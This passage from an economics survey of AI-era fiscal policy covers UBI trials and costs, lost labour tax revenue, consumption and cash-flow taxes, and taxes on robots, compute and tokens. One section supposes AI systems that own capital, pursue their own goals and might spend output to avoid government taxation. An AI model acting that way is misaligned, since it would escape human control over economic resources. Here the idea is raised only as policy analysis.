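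The Kenyan trial is the closest to a real UBI because it pays whole villages for up to twelve years. The charity GiveDirectly paid another 80 villages monthly for two years, gave 71 a lump sum of about $500 a person, and left 100 without payments for comparison. Banerjee and colleagues (2023) found in *Universal Basic Income* that people moved from working for wages to running their own businesses. Villages promised twelve years of payments expanded their businesses more than those promised two, although both had received the same amount so far. Because the promise of future payments changed what people did, a short trial may be a poor guide to the effects of a permanent payment.

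### What no trial can show

In all four trials, the money came from outside and went to a tiny part of the economy. A thousand people scattered across two states can't push up rents, but a UBI for everyone might, especially in cities that are short of housing. The best evidence on prices comes from another GiveDirectly project in Kenya, which gave one-off payments of about $1,000 to more than 10,000 households. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger et al., 2022) found that local prices rose by only about 0.1%. But the Kenyan villages may have had spare workers and equipment, and nobody there paid a tax to fund the payments.

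Income support for everyone could also raise or lower wages. Employers might have to pay more for unpleasant work if everyone could afford to refuse it. But they might also be able to pay less, because workers would rely less on their wages to live. A trial can't show which effect would be larger, because employers hardly notice a few recipients among all their applicants.

Trials also can't measure the effect of the taxes needed to fund a national scheme. Many workers would receive the payment but pay more tax, and both might lead them to work less. A national scheme might change norms about work too. The recipients in Texas lived among people who still worked, and few would give up a career for three years of payments. Alaska's oil fund pays a permanent dividend to nearly everyone in the state, but it is usually only $1,000 to $2,000 a year, too little to live on.

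The trials also took place in economies where jobs were available. They mainly tested whether cash discourages work, which would matter much less if machines could do most jobs.

### What $12,000 a year for everyone would cost

The OpenResearch payment, $12,000 a year, is a useful size to test. The United States has about 342 million residents and a GDP of roughly $32 trillion. Paying all of them would cost:

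342 million × $12,000 = $4.1 trillion, or about 13% of GDP.

This gross cost equals half of all the taxes that American governments collect. But most people would pay some of the money back through the tax that funded it, so the amount that moves from one person to another is much smaller.

Suppose a flat income tax pays for the whole scheme, and the fifths of the population, from poorest to richest, receive 4%, 9%, 14%, 21% and 52% of income. This distribution is about as unequal as American incomes before taxes and benefits.

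| Fifth of the population | Payment per person | Average tax per person | Net gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest | $12,000 | $2,400 | +$9,600 |
| Second | $12,000 | $5,400 | +$6,600 |
| Middle | $12,000 | $8,400 | +$3,600 |
| Fourth | $12,000 | $12,600 | −$600 |
| Richest | $12,000 | $31,200 | −$19,200 |

The lower three groups gain about $1.4 trillion in total, or 4.2% of GDP. This is the net cost, a third of the gross cost. Supporters of UBI like to quote the net figure and opponents the gross one. Both are relevant, because the net cost measures how much the richer part of the population gives up, while the gross cost determines the tax rate. If taxable income were 70% of GDP, the flat tax would have to be 18%, and everyone would pay it on each extra dollar they earned, on top of existing taxes. Cutting other benefits could lower the rate, but disabled people, for example, may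 need far more than $12,000.

Andrey Fradkin, who interviewed Marinescu, objects that the job losses could come well before the economic gains. If AI added half a percentage point to growth each year, GDP would be about 2.5% higher after five years, which wouldn't cover even the net cost of a $12,000 UBI. In the extreme scenario, the same UBI would take about 9% of GDP in 2030, which is much easier to afford. Korinek and colleagues calculate that it would take about as much to replace everything cognitive workers had lost. But a UBI would spread that money over everyone, including electricians whose pay had risen by a third, and leave a former manager with $12,000.

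### Whether a UBI reduces inequality

Growiec and colleagues claim that a UBI alone is neutral for inequality, because adding the same amount to every income doesn't change the variance, a measure of how widely incomes are spread. For example, if two people have incomes of 20 and 100, giving both the same amount leaves the gap between them at 80.

| | Poorer person | Richer person | Gap | Ratio |
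|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 | 100 | 80 | 5.0 |
| Each receives 15 from outside | 35 | 115 | 80 | 3.3 |
| 25% tax, shared equally | 30 | 90 | 60 | 3.0 |

The paper is right that the gap stays at 80 when the money comes from outside, but the richer person now has 3.3 times as much as the poorer one instead of five times. The paper's own formula divides incomes by the average before calculating the variance. By that measure, inequality falls by more than a third, so the paper's claim is wrong.

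They are right that the result depends on who pays. Suppose one person earns 20 and another earns 100. Taking 15 from each and giving it back would change nothing. With a 25% tax, the poorer person pays 5, the richer person pays 25, and each gets back 15. They end up with 30 and 90, so both the gap and the ratio between their incomes shrink. Growiec and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a UBI funded by a tax on capital.

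### Keeping the payment in line with growth

A fixed payment would soon become a much smaller share of a fast-growing economy. If GDP grew by 15.4% a year, as it does at the end of the extreme scenario, $12,000 a person would shrink from 13% of GDP to about 3% in ten years. Linking the payment to consumer prices would preserve what it could buy, but recipients would fall further behind everyone else and might be outbid for things that stay scarce, such as land.

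The choice of index makes a big difference. Suppose a UBI would be worth $12,000 in 2030 without AI. In the extreme scenario, it would be worth:

| Linked to | Payment in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Consumer prices | $12,000 |
| Average wage | $13,200 |
| GDP per person | $15,900 |
| Capital income per person | $21,700 |

Wages are the natural index for support payments today, and US pensions already use them, but they would be a bad choice if AI held wages down. Growiec and colleagues favour linking payments to capital income, since nearly all income would come from capital under full automation, though they expect capital owners to lobby against this. Capital income also falls sharply in a financial crash, when more people might depend on the payments, so a government would probably want to use an average over several years.

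### Whether payments should depend on work

Many benefits now require people to work or look for work. In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (2022), Korinek and Megan Juelfs study when this would still make sense if machines drove wages down. They ask how a government seeking the greatest total well-being would divide up work and income. As machines produced more, such a government would let people stop working, starting with those who produced the least and liked their jobs the least.

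If someone's work is worth $10 an hour and they would give up $15 to avoid an hour of it, making them work to qualify for a benefit wastes $5 an hour. Someone who enjoys the work needs no condition, because they will do it anyway. As Korinek and Lockwood summarise the result, a work condition is desirable only if work has benefits that people fail to take into account. For example, a person might underestimate how lonely they would be without colleagues, or a town might become less stable if many of its residents had nothing to do. Korinek and Juelfs suggest that even then, society might eventually find better ways to provide friendship and stability.

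Democracy Journal's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* rejects UBI and argues instead for a "people with purpose preference", under which governments would steer AI towards helping workers and create new jobs where it replaced them. It treats contributing to society as a basic part of human dignity, and so objects to policies that are neutral about work.

The economist Betsey Stevenson doubts that jobs give most people their sense of purpose. According to the University of Michigan's Ford School, she notes that people in richer countries report less sense of purpose, and she thinks community ties matter more. The comparison is weak evidence because rich and poor countries also differ in religion, family life and many other ways. It also can't show what happens to people who lose a job they valued. But the argument that jobs provide dignity is also incomplete, because a job that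 exists only to keep someone busy may not provide much dignity.

The two sides disagree less about the next few years than about full automation. While useful jobs remain, wage insurance and public jobs can support people while keeping them in work. Once there are too few jobs, requiring people to look for work mainly punishes those who can't find it. American food stamps already have this kind of requirement for adults without disabilities, as Marinescu points out, so mass unemployment could cut people off from food aid just when they have no wages to buy food.

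## Replacing revenue from taxes on labour

Without AI, labour would receive 60% of US income in 2030, so a 30% tax on all labour income would raise 18% of GDP. In the extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues, GDP is a third larger but labour's share falls to 45.2%. The tax then raises almost the same amount after inflation, but only 13.6% of GDP. To get back to 18%, the government would also need to tax all capital income at about 8%.

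This is only an illustration, because no rich country relies on one flat tax on wages, and existing taxes on capital would bring in more as capital income grew. If the government already taxed capital income at 15%, its total revenue would fall from 24% of GDP to 21.8%, and raising that rate to about 19% would make up the loss. The arithmetic also ignores that investors would supply less capital if the government taxed it more, which would lower wages.

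The lost revenue is also smaller than the new spending. Keeping cognitive workers' income at its no-AI level would cost about 9% of GDP, about twice the 4.4% shortfall in labour tax revenue.

### The same sum or the same share

Whether the government faces a shortfall depends on what it has to pay for. If costs didn't rise, the same revenue would buy roughly what it bought before. But if people expect hospitals, schools and pensions to improve along with everything else, the government needs revenue closer to a constant share of GDP.

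Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, estimate how much this matters in the European Union, where governments tax labour income at an average of 37% and capital income at 19.6%. In their main scenario, machines take over another 5 of every 100 tasks in the private sector and another 2.5 in public services. Output grows by 12% to 14%. The table shows how much the yearly deficit, before interest payments, changes if tax rates stay the same. (Value added is GDP before taxes on products.)

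| | Change in the deficit, % of value added |
|---|---|
| Public services grow by 11%, in line with demand | +0.87 |
| Public services grow by 7.3% | 0 |
| Public services don't grow | −1.54 |
| Foreigners own all the new capital and pay tax only at home | +2.9 |

Nearly all of the 0.87-point rise in the deficit comes from income shifting from wages to profits, which are taxed less. Labour's share of income falls by about 4.5 points, and each euro that moves from wages to profits costs the government 17.4 cents. Public services also become relatively more expensive because they are labour-intensive and wages rise, but this adds less than 0.1 points. The gap between the tax rates on wages and profits therefore explains most of the differences between countries. The deficit rises by 0.41 points in Luxembourg, where the gap is about 7 points, and by 1.43 points in Slovakia, where it is 29.

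Automating public services faster doesn't reduce the deficit if the services keep growing with demand. It makes each operation or lesson cheaper, but it also makes the economy larger, which raises demand for the services, and all of the extra income goes to lightly taxed capital. With private automation at 5 points, the deficit rises by 0.83 points if public automation is zero and by 0.92 points if it is also 5 points.

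These amounts are modest, about two thirds of what the EU expects population ageing to add to public spending by 2070. The extreme scenario's 14.8-point fall in the labour share, with the same gap between tax rates, would cost a European budget more, about 2.6% of value added. The model also assumes full employment, so it leaves out the cost of supporting people who lose their jobs.

Limiting the growth of cash benefits could make up for the lost revenue, at the expense of the people who receive them. These benefits amount to 17.6% of value added in the EU. If they rose only with consumer prices, their share would fall by 2 percentage points in the main scenario, which would more than offset the 0.87-point rise in the deficit.

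American projections depend on the same choice. Dynan and colleagues find that if AI raises everyone's income by the same proportion, federal debt after 30 years is lower by 39% of GDP. Spending that grows more slowly than GDP accounts for 30 of those points, and higher revenue for only 2. They warn that the improvement may be partly illusory, because Congress has kept revenue and most spending outside pensions and health care roughly stable relative to GDP for decades.

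The gap between tax rates also has a large effect on debt in the United States. In one scenario where all the gains go to capital, taxing those gains at the average rate for the richest fifth of households would lower debt by 94% of GDP instead of 49%.

### How much a tax on wages can raise

The obvious response to a shrinking tax base is a higher rate. Korinek and Lockwood work out how far that can go. When the tax on wages rises, people work less, so beyond some rate the government loses revenue. The most it can raise, as a share of output, is

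(1 − a) / (1 + e(1 − a)),

where a is the capital share and e measures how strongly people change their hours when take-home pay changes. With e at 0.5, a 10% cut in take-home pay reduces hours by about 5%. The formula gives revenue as a share of the output that remains after people have cut their hours. The last column below compares the same revenue with what the economy would produce without the tax.

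| Labour share | Rate that raises most | Maximum revenue, % of remaining output | Maximum revenue, % of output without the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% | 30% |
| 45% | 82% | 37% | 25% |
| 10% | 95% | 10% | 8% |

A sensible government would not set rates this high, because at a labour share of 60%, a 77% tax would halve the hours people work and cut output by more than a third. The formula holds the capital stock fixed, although investors would probably build less if fewer people worked.

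The extreme scenario for 2030 leaves labour taxes well below the ceiling. Raising the labour tax from 30% to 40% would bring revenue back to 18% of GDP, though people would work about 7% fewer hours. The stronger objection is that the increase would take more from office workers whose pay had already fallen, while the owners of capital, whose income was up 81%, would pay nothing extra. It would also give firms another reason to replace workers. But if the labour share fell to 10%, no tax on wages could fund a modern state.

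### Why the theory favours taxing consumption

Korinek and Lockwood's main argument for moving from labour taxes to consumption taxes is that a constant tax on consumption is the same as a tax on wages plus a one-off tax on existing wealth.

A 25% consumption tax adds $25 to the price of $100 of goods. Someone who earns $10,000 and spends it all gets $8,000 of goods and pays $2,000 in tax, just as they would under a 20% tax on wages. The result is the same if they save the money first, because the tax takes a fifth of whatever they eventually spend. But someone who already has $10,000 in the bank pays nothing under the wage tax and $2,000 under the consumption tax when they spend it. The same applies to a founder who holds billions in AI shares.

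A tax on the return to saving works differently. The table shows how much each tax reduces what a worker can buy with savings that earn 5% a year.

| Spends the money after | 20% tax on wages | 25% tax on consumption | 30% tax on the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | −20% | −20% | −1% |
| 20 years | −20% | −20% | −25% |
| 40 years | −20% | −20% | −44% |

A tax on the normal return to saving penalises people for waiting to spend, so they save less and the economy ends up with fewer machines. A consumption tax takes the same share no matter when they spend. Korinek and Lockwood prove that, in their model, a government could abolish its tax on the normal return, raise the same revenue by taxing consumption and leave nobody worse off.

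The proof needs three assumptions that an AI transition would probably violate. It assumes that rich and poor people divide their spending between present and future in the same proportions, but the rich save more. It also assumes that each person's earning power stays constant, which AI might change. Finally, it assumes that everyone can borrow freely. A 25-year-old with no savings and no access to credit gains nothing when the government stops taxing returns, but still pays more in the shops. The result is a good reason to be careful with taxes on capital, but it doesn't prove that real governments should avoid them.

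In a limiting case with no paid work, the optimal consumption tax in the model is enormous. People then differ only in how much capital they own. The government could make consumption almost equal by raising the tax without limit and sharing out the revenue, and nobody would have a reason to invest less. In practice, people would evade the tax, trade on the black market or do more for themselves at home.

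### A rate of 37.5%

US taxes are about a quarter of GDP, and consumption is about two thirds. Korinek and Lockwood therefore calculate that raising all of that revenue from consumption would take a tax rate of about 37.5%. On the same basis, the average consumption tax rate in the EU is 19.6%, according to Bastani and colleagues, and European governments also have other large taxes.

A 37.5% rate would be enough only if nobody evaded the tax and Congress exempted nothing. If a quarter of consumption went untaxed, the rate would have to be 50%. It would also have to rise if an AI boom shifted more of the economy's output from consumption to data centres. In Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, where people consume only 44% of output, the rate would be 57%.

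Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, a comment for the National Bureau of Economic Research, expects much less trouble. He thinks relatively low tax rates would be enough in an age of abundance, and that the change would not be radical, since most rich countries already have a value-added tax. Even in the United States, tax breaks for saving make the income tax resemble a consumption tax for most households, a point Korinek and Lockwood accept in the later version of their paper. But low rates are enough only if public spending grows more slowly than the economy. If spending grows as fast, abundance raises the government's costs as well as its revenue.

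The details of the tax would also matter more at high rates, because the economic damage grows roughly with the square of the rate. A uniform tax makes a dishwasher more expensive but leaves washing up by hand untaxed. Korinek and Lockwood suggest higher rates on goods that people use in time-consuming activities or together with things the government can't tax. Weinzierl doubts that the benefits would justify the complexity, and points out that AI will change which activities go untaxed. A ministry would do better to start with a broad tax and few exemptions.

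### Who would pay it

Poorer households spend a larger share of their income, so a consumption tax on its own is regressive. At a 37.5% rate, a household that earns $30,000 and spends all of it pays 27% of its income in tax, while one that earns $300,000 and spends half pays 14%.

Korinek and Lockwood deal with this by paying everyone the same amount out of the revenue, which makes the system progressive overall but requires a higher tax rate. If the US government still needed a quarter of GDP for everything else, adding a payment worth 5% of GDP, or about $4,700 a person, would raise the rate from 37.5% to 45%. The payment would cover the tax on roughly the first $15,000 that each person spent. Dynan and colleagues suggest something similar, a value-added tax that excludes moderate amounts of consumption, so that it falls mainly on people with a lot of capital.

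Existing savers have a stronger complaint, because they would be taxed twice on the same earnings. Consider someone who earned $10,000, paid 30% income tax and saved the remaining $7,000. If a 37.5% consumption tax were then introduced, those savings would buy only about $5,100 of goods, and the two taxes together would have taken nearly half of the original pay.

Some retirees would avoid being taxed twice if a consumption tax replaced income tax. Americans who put untaxed income into a retirement account owe income tax when they withdraw it, so they would pay the new tax instead of the old one. Social Security payments rise with consumer prices, which would normally include the new tax. People who had saved out of taxed income would lose, because they would be taxed again when they spent their savings.

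A government switching to a consumption tax could exempt savings that people already had, but then it would also exempt the fortunes that AI had already created. A consumption tax that exempts existing wealth is just a tax on wages, with the same shrinking base. The more promising compromise is to exempt a fixed amount of savings per person and tax the rest.

The tax on existing wealth causes little economic damage only if people don't expect it. If investors expected the rate to keep rising, they would spend sooner and invest less. Korinek and Lockwood reject an explicit one-off levy on wealth partly because governments can't credibly promise not to repeat it, and the same worry applies to a consumption tax that rises every few years.

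If AI's effects on the economy are uncertain, a government could wait to introduce a consumption tax. Dynan and colleagues point out that it could introduce the tax after AI had made some people extremely rich and still collect most of the revenue, because those people would not have spent much of their wealth yet.

### Land, other rents and the cash-flow tax

Taxes on economic rent, such as the rent from a plot of land, avoid much of this trade-off. Korinek and Lockwood expect satellite orbital slots and deposits of the rare earths used in computing hardware to become more important sources of rent as AI spreads. Governments make little use of these taxes today, partly because rent is hard to identify. High taxes on known mineral deposits, for example, could discourage companies from looking for new ones.

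Taxes on land and minerals probably can't replace the lost revenue alone. If natural resources earn at most 5% of world income, as Trammell and Patel estimate, an 80% tax on those earnings would raise at most 4% of world income. Monopoly profits in AI could be a much larger source of rent, but they are hard to distinguish from other profits.

A cash-flow tax can separate them without an inspector having to decide what a normal return is. A company deducts the full cost of an investment in the year it pays for it, gets no deduction for interest, and pays tax on everything the investment brings in. Suppose the rate is 30% and a company spends $100 million on a data centre.

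| | Earns the normal 6% | Earns 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Tax saved when the company invests | $30.0m | $30.0m |
| Company's own money at stake | $70.0m | $70.0m |
| Receipts a year later | $106.0m | $150.0m |
| Tax on receipts | $31.8m | $45.0m |
| Company keeps | $74.2m | $105.0m |
| Company's return on its own money | 6% | 50% |

In effect, the government pays for 30% of the data centre and receives 30% of what it earns. The company's rate of return doesn't change, so every investment that was worth making before the tax is still worth making. If the data centre earns 6%, the government gets just a normal return on its $30 million. If it earns 50%, the government gets $13.2 million on top of that normal return, which is 30% of the rent.

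This works only if the government treats losses the same way as gains. In the earlier example, investors put $10 million into each of ten AI start-ups, nine failed and the tenth paid back $106 million. If all ten received their tax saving in cash, the investors would still make the normal return of 6%. If the nine failures got nothing because they had no profits to deduct their costs from, the investors would pay $28.8 million in tax on the winner and get back $77.2 million of their $100 million, a 23% loss from a tax meant to fall only on rent. Finance ministries dislike paying cash to companies that lose money, partly because it invites fraud, but a cash-flow tax without refunds could seriously harm risky investment.

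Existing corporate taxes are a poor approximation of a tax that exempts the normal return on investment. Companies can deduct depreciation and interest, which together come close to exempting that return. But if the law lets them write off equipment faster than it wears out and also deduct the interest on the loan that paid for it, the tax can become a subsidy. A company that borrows to buy AI chips for a data centre could benefit from both deductions.

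### Taxing the normal return as well

In Korinek and Lockwood's model, some tax on capital income, including the normal return, is desirable if evasion or politics limits the consumption tax and wealth is very unequal. Where there is no such tax already, a small one redistributes a useful amount and barely affects saving. The best rate is higher if the government can't tell rent from normal returns, because part of the tax then falls on rent, where it does no damage.

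Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez would tax the normal return to capital even in today's economy. Their position looks stronger during an AI transition than the standard theory suggests, because wages become less predictable and a few people own most of the capital. But workers still depend on investment during the transition, so some of the tax would come out of their wages. A moderate rate is therefore easier to defend than either zero or the rate on labour.

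The United States is already close to exempting new machines from tax. Dynan and colleagues cite official estimates that the tax rate is about 6% on new equipment that earns just enough to justify the investment, compared with about 21% on buildings. The government has more room to tax existing wealth and unusually high profits. Dynan and colleagues describe a proposal from the legal scholar Zachary Liscow that would need no new kind of tax. It would restore earlier rates of corporate tax and top income tax, and end the rule that wipes out the tax on capital gains when the owner dies. Liscow estimates that existing taxes cover about 60% of the economic income of the richest 0.1%.

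Others would tax wealth itself. Dynan and colleagues also cite an estimate that California's billionaires paid individual income tax worth only 0.2% of their wealth a year from 2023 to 2025. A consumption tax would not raise that share quickly. A billionaire who spent 1% of their fortune each year would pay less than 0.3% of it under a 37.5% tax. A wealth tax would collect the money sooner, but someone has to value private companies every year, owners can move, and it's unclear whether the US constitution allows a federal wealth tax.

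Politics may limit tax revenue more than economics does. Federal revenue as a share of GDP has shown no trend for six decades, and Congress passed large tax cuts in 2017 and 2025. Real median income is more than 50% higher than it was half a century ago, yet voters remain reluctant to pay more tax, so Dynan and colleagues doubt that higher incomes alone solve budget problems.

Weinzierl thinks politics could also favour taxes on capital. Most countries tax dividends, capital gains and company profits, although standard theory advises against it. He argues that they do so because taxing the owners of capital makes people more willing to accept the economic system, and that this benefit could far outweigh the lost investment. If AI made a small group of owners vastly richer, demand for such taxes would presumably grow. He explains why these taxes survive, but not how high they should be.

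### If AI systems own the capital

A consumption tax raises money only when people spend. Korinek and Lockwood therefore describe a second stage, in which most of the economy's income is not spent on consumption. A few owners might have more than they could ever use and reinvest nearly all of it, or AI systems might control the capital themselves and use it to pursue their own goals. In either case, the government would have to tax the capital directly.

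They compare the problem to harvesting a growing forest. Each year the AI system's capital produces output. The system spends part of this output on its own goals, and the government can't tax that part. The government then takes a fraction of everything that's left, including the capital itself, and people live on the proceeds. The rest becomes next year's capital, so taking more now leaves less to take later.

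In the simplest version, the best tax rate is

1 − β,

where β, the discount factor, is the weight people give to well-being next year compared with this year. With the usual value of 0.96, the rate is 4%. It doesn't depend on how productive the AI is. Faster growth is a reason to leave more capital in place, because it will multiply. It is also a reason to take more now, because people in the future will be much richer. In this version the two reasons cancel out exactly.

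If people care more about keeping their living standards even over time, the second reason wins. The formula becomes

1 − β^θ × R^(θ − 1),

where θ measures how willing people are to shift consumption between years, and R is what each dollar of capital has become by the end of the year, after the AI's own spending. With θ at 0.5 and R at 1.2, the rate is about 11%.

Both rates sound low because they apply to the whole stock of capital, so they work more like a yearly wealth tax than a tax on profit. Suppose the AI system starts the year with $100 billion and ends it with $120 billion.

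| | 4% rate | 11% rate |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in the first year | $4.8bn | $12.7bn |
| Revenue as a share of the $20bn gain | 24% | 63% |
| Yearly growth of the capital after tax | 15.2% | 7.3% |

The higher rate gives people more than twice as much at first. After about 14 years, the lower rate brings in more each year because the capital has grown much larger under it.

Neither number is a serious basis for a tax law. The 4% depends entirely on how impatient people are, and would be 1% with a β of 0.99. In the simplest version of the model, a society that valued future people's well-being as much as its own would take almost nothing. The model also assumes that the AI system spends the same share of its output on its own goals whatever the tax rate. A real system might respond to a high tax by spending more before the government could collect. Still, the model shows that the advice against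 taxing capital reverses once nobody consumes the income, and that growth alone is not a reason to leave the capital untaxed.

Korinek and Lockwood would base this tax on the corporate income tax, which already applies to legal entities that aren't people. They would have to redesign it, since it now nearly exempts the return they want to tax.

Weinzierl asks why AI systems would let people tax them. If humans are still in charge, he sees little difficulty, because governments already tax capital and it would hardly matter if the tax slowed the boom somewhat. If humans are not in charge, he doubts that taxation would mean anything. This is a serious gap in the second-stage theory, because its formula for how much to tax assumes that the government can still collect the tax.

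The theory could also apply without a tax. Korinek and Lockwood note that, in its simplest version, a nonprofit whose AI shared human goals would choose to hand over the same 4% a year. This would require trust in the nonprofit and its AI instead of tax enforcement.

Such taxes would affect Anthropic, and Korinek was an unpaid member of its Economic Advisory Council when the paper came out in January 2026. According to the editor's note in Brookings' *Future tax policy*, Anthropic had no input into the analysis and no right to review the recommendations. Hendrick (2025), in *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI's Economic Impact on New Council*, quotes him describing the role as giving research guidance and feedback on the company's economic assessments. The connection is relevant because AI companies would probably prefer a tax on consumers to a tax on their computers. But the advice to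 exempt the normal return is decades older than Anthropic, and the paper also recommends taxing monopoly profits heavily.

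## Deciding whether to tax robots, computing power and AI output

Most politicians who want revenue from AI would tax it directly, through its chips, data centres, robots or sales, rather than start with a general tax on consumption. Ramzanali (2026) lists the options in *34 Ways to Tax AI* and says they attract interest partly because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI aren't profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. But many of these taxes would fall on things businesses use to produce other things, and there is a strong argument against taxing those.

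### What a tax on business inputs does

In 1971 the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that a government with a good set of other taxes should tax what people consume and not what firms use to produce it. Economists call this production efficiency. Suppose an accountancy firm buys services from an AI company and prepares tax returns for households. The firm can do each return with $40 of AI and $60 of staff time, or with $108 of staff time alone, and competition keeps its price equal to its cost.

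| Per tax return | No tax | 30% tax on the AI | 8% tax on the final price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's cost with AI | $100 | $112 | $100 |
| Firm's cost without AI | $108 | $108 | $108 |
| Method the firm chooses | AI | Staff only | AI |
| Price the household pays | $100 | $108 | $108 |
| Tax revenue | $0 | $0 | $8 |

A 10% tax on the AI would add $4 to the firm's costs. The firm would keep using AI and pass the $4 on to its customers. At 30%, it would go back to staff because that would be cheaper. Households would then pay $108, the same as under the tax on the final price, but the government would collect nothing. The firm would spend $48 on extra staff time to replace $40 of AI, wasting $8. Even at rates too low to change the firm's method, the tax would fall unevenly on shoppers, because the amount hidden in each product's price would depend on how much AI its suppliers used.

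The example assumes that the accountants could have produced something else worth $48. If they would otherwise have been unemployed, the tax wastes much less, and perhaps nothing.

### When taxing machines makes sense

Most of the exceptions arise because governments can't easily compensate the people who lose from automation. An income tax depends on how much someone earns, so it treats a clerk competing with a machine the same as a nurse on the same salary. A tax on the machine raises the clerk's pay relative to the nurse's. That can justify some inefficiency in production, but how much depends on who loses and whether they can change jobs.

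In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles assume that older people in routine jobs can't change occupation, while young people can still choose one. In their model, the best policy is to tax robots until the older workers retire, then drop the tax to zero.

In Thuemmel's *Optimal Taxation of Robots* (2023), routine workers are in the middle of the pay scale. A robot tax therefore narrows the pay gap between them and the best-paid workers but widens the gap between them and the worst-paid, so the best policy could in principle be a subsidy. For the United States, he finds that the best policy is a tax, but its benefits are small and almost vanish as robots get cheaper. Costinot and Werning's *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023) uses evidence on how robots have affected wages at different levels of pay to estimate that the best tax is 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value.

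Even these low rates may be too high. *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (Nakatani and Miyamoto, 2026) compares taxes on capital income, unskilled wages, automation equipment and consumption, using a model, fitted to the US economy, in which automation displaces unskilled workers. Under the baseline assumptions, the best tax rate on automation equipment is zero.

All four models were built for machines that replace low-paid or middle-paid workers, but AI may replace high-paid ones. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) divides workers into cognitive and manual, and assumes that more AI lowers cognitive pay relative to manual pay. As long as cognitive workers are better off, AI narrows the gap between the groups, and the best policy is to subsidise AI and tax traditional machinery. Once AI has made manual workers the better-off group,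 more AI widens the gap, and the best policy is to tax AI and subsidise traditional machinery and manual work.

They describe the turning point as the moment when cognitive workers start to consider manual jobs. That description is loose, because workers in their model can't switch types. The formal result depends on which group the government has to stop from working less to qualify for the other group's lower taxes. A ministry would therefore learn more from tracking relative pay than from counting accountants who retrain as electricians.

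In the substantial scenario for 2030, cognitive workers' pay falls by only 6% relative to everyone else's, so the model would almost certainly still imply a subsidy. In the extreme scenario it falls by 34%, so cognitive workers would end up earning less than other workers if they had previously earned up to 51% more. The model gives no tax rate for either case.

These results can be reconciled, since a tax on machines helps if it protects the worse-off group, and a subsidy helps if the machines mainly compete with the better-off. *AI, Automation and Taxation* (Bastani and Waldenström, 2024) makes a related case for taxing the kinds of capital that raise the productivity of high earners. The evidence doesn't yet show clearly whose pay AI will lower most, so it is uncertain whether a tax or a subsidy would be better. Where the models produce specific tax rates, those rates are far too low to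 replace lost revenue from taxes on wages.

(Korinek and Stiglitz also suggest using such taxes to steer research towards tools that help workers, which is a separate argument.)

### A tax code that already favours machines

Existing taxes already affect the choice between a worker and a machine. Suppose someone would do a job for $56,000 after tax. With a 30% tax on wages, the employer has to pay $80,000. A machine that bears almost no tax can do the same job for $70,000 a year. If the firm buys the machine, it saves $10,000, but the government loses $24,000 in tax. The country is $14,000 worse off because the machine uses $70,000 of resources to replace work that a person would have done for $56,000.

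In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) argue that this leads American firms to automate too much, and that the bias has grown. They estimate that moving from the tax system of the 2010s to the best mix of taxes on labour and capital would raise employment by 4.02% and the labour share by 0.78 percentage points. They would tax automation itself only if governments couldn't correct the rates on labour and capital. The gain in employment is substantial, but the gain in the labour share is about a twentieth of the fall in the extreme scenario.

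This conflicts with the advice to exempt the normal return on capital. Moving from wage taxes to consumption taxes doesn't remove the bias, because the worker in the example would still ask for $80,000 if an equivalent consumption tax reduced what the money could buy. The two schools disagree mainly about how much investment a tax on capital would discourage and how badly the labour market already works. If many people want jobs at current wages and can't find them, the case for cutting taxes on labour first is strong. But a ministry with a shrinking tax base would have to replace the lost revenue from other sources.

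Both schools should be able to agree on ending outright subsidies. Ramzanali reports that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, and that Microsoft's effective tax rate was 2.4%, compared with a standard rate of 21%. Part of such a break only delays tax, since a company that writes off its servers immediately can't deduct them again later. But if the company also deducts the interest on money it borrowed to buy them, the break can become a subsidy.

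Many states exempt data centre equipment from sales tax. Production efficiency supports this exemption because servers are business inputs, but it equally supports exempting other businesses' inputs, such as a restaurant's ovens. Reductions in property tax are harder to defend, because part of that tax falls on land, which can't move to another state.

### What each proposal really taxes

The effects of an AI tax depend most on whether the buyer is a household or a business, and they are hard to predict from the tax's name.

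| Example | What the tax amounts to |
|---|---|
| A warehouse owner pays a yearly fee for each robot | Tax on capital |
| A cloud company pays a fee for each AI chip it owns | Tax on capital |
| A law firm pays a tax on the AI output it buys | Tax on a business input |
| A student pays a tax on a chatbot subscription | Consumption tax |
| A pensioner pays a tax on a robot cleaning service | Consumption tax |

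Korinek and Lockwood recommend consumption taxes while people still do most of the spending. They would save taxes on robots and computing power mainly for a later stage, when AI systems own the capital. Unlike a fee on every chip, a tax on a chip maker's monopoly profits doesn't raise the cost of building a data centre.

Robots are also hard to define. A mechanical arm in a car factory is clearly a robot, but a cash machine and a self-driving tractor are debatable, and accounting software isn't a robot, although it can replace more clerks than any of those machines. Firms would redesign or relabel machines to avoid the tax.

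Computing power is easier to count, especially if governments charge for it before companies build it. In their survey of redistributive policies, Growiec and colleagues discuss a plan by Larsen and colleagues for countries to cap the production of robots and computing power, auction permits to build them, and pay the revenue to citizens. If a chip cost $30,000 and a permit to make it cost $10,000, the permit would work like a 33% tax on the chip. The permits would be harder to evade than a tax on profits, but the cap would deliberately limit investment, which could lower wages while workers still depend on capital.

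A tax on data centres' electricity would also raise the cost of computing, but it is better justified if the power stations pollute or other customers have to pay for new power lines. Growiec and colleagues add that electricity is easy to meter. The tax should depend on the damage each unit of electricity does, not on how many jobs the data centre replaces.

### Measuring and checking tokens

AI companies already bill many of their customers by the token, the small unit of text or data that AI models process. Representative Greg Casar argues in The American Prospect that this makes a tax on tokens practical. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), a paper by Oxford researchers, gives the most detailed plan. It proposes a percentage tax on what a provider charges for tokens, levied where the customer is. The tax would apply only to final consumption and only to providers with revenue above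 a threshold.

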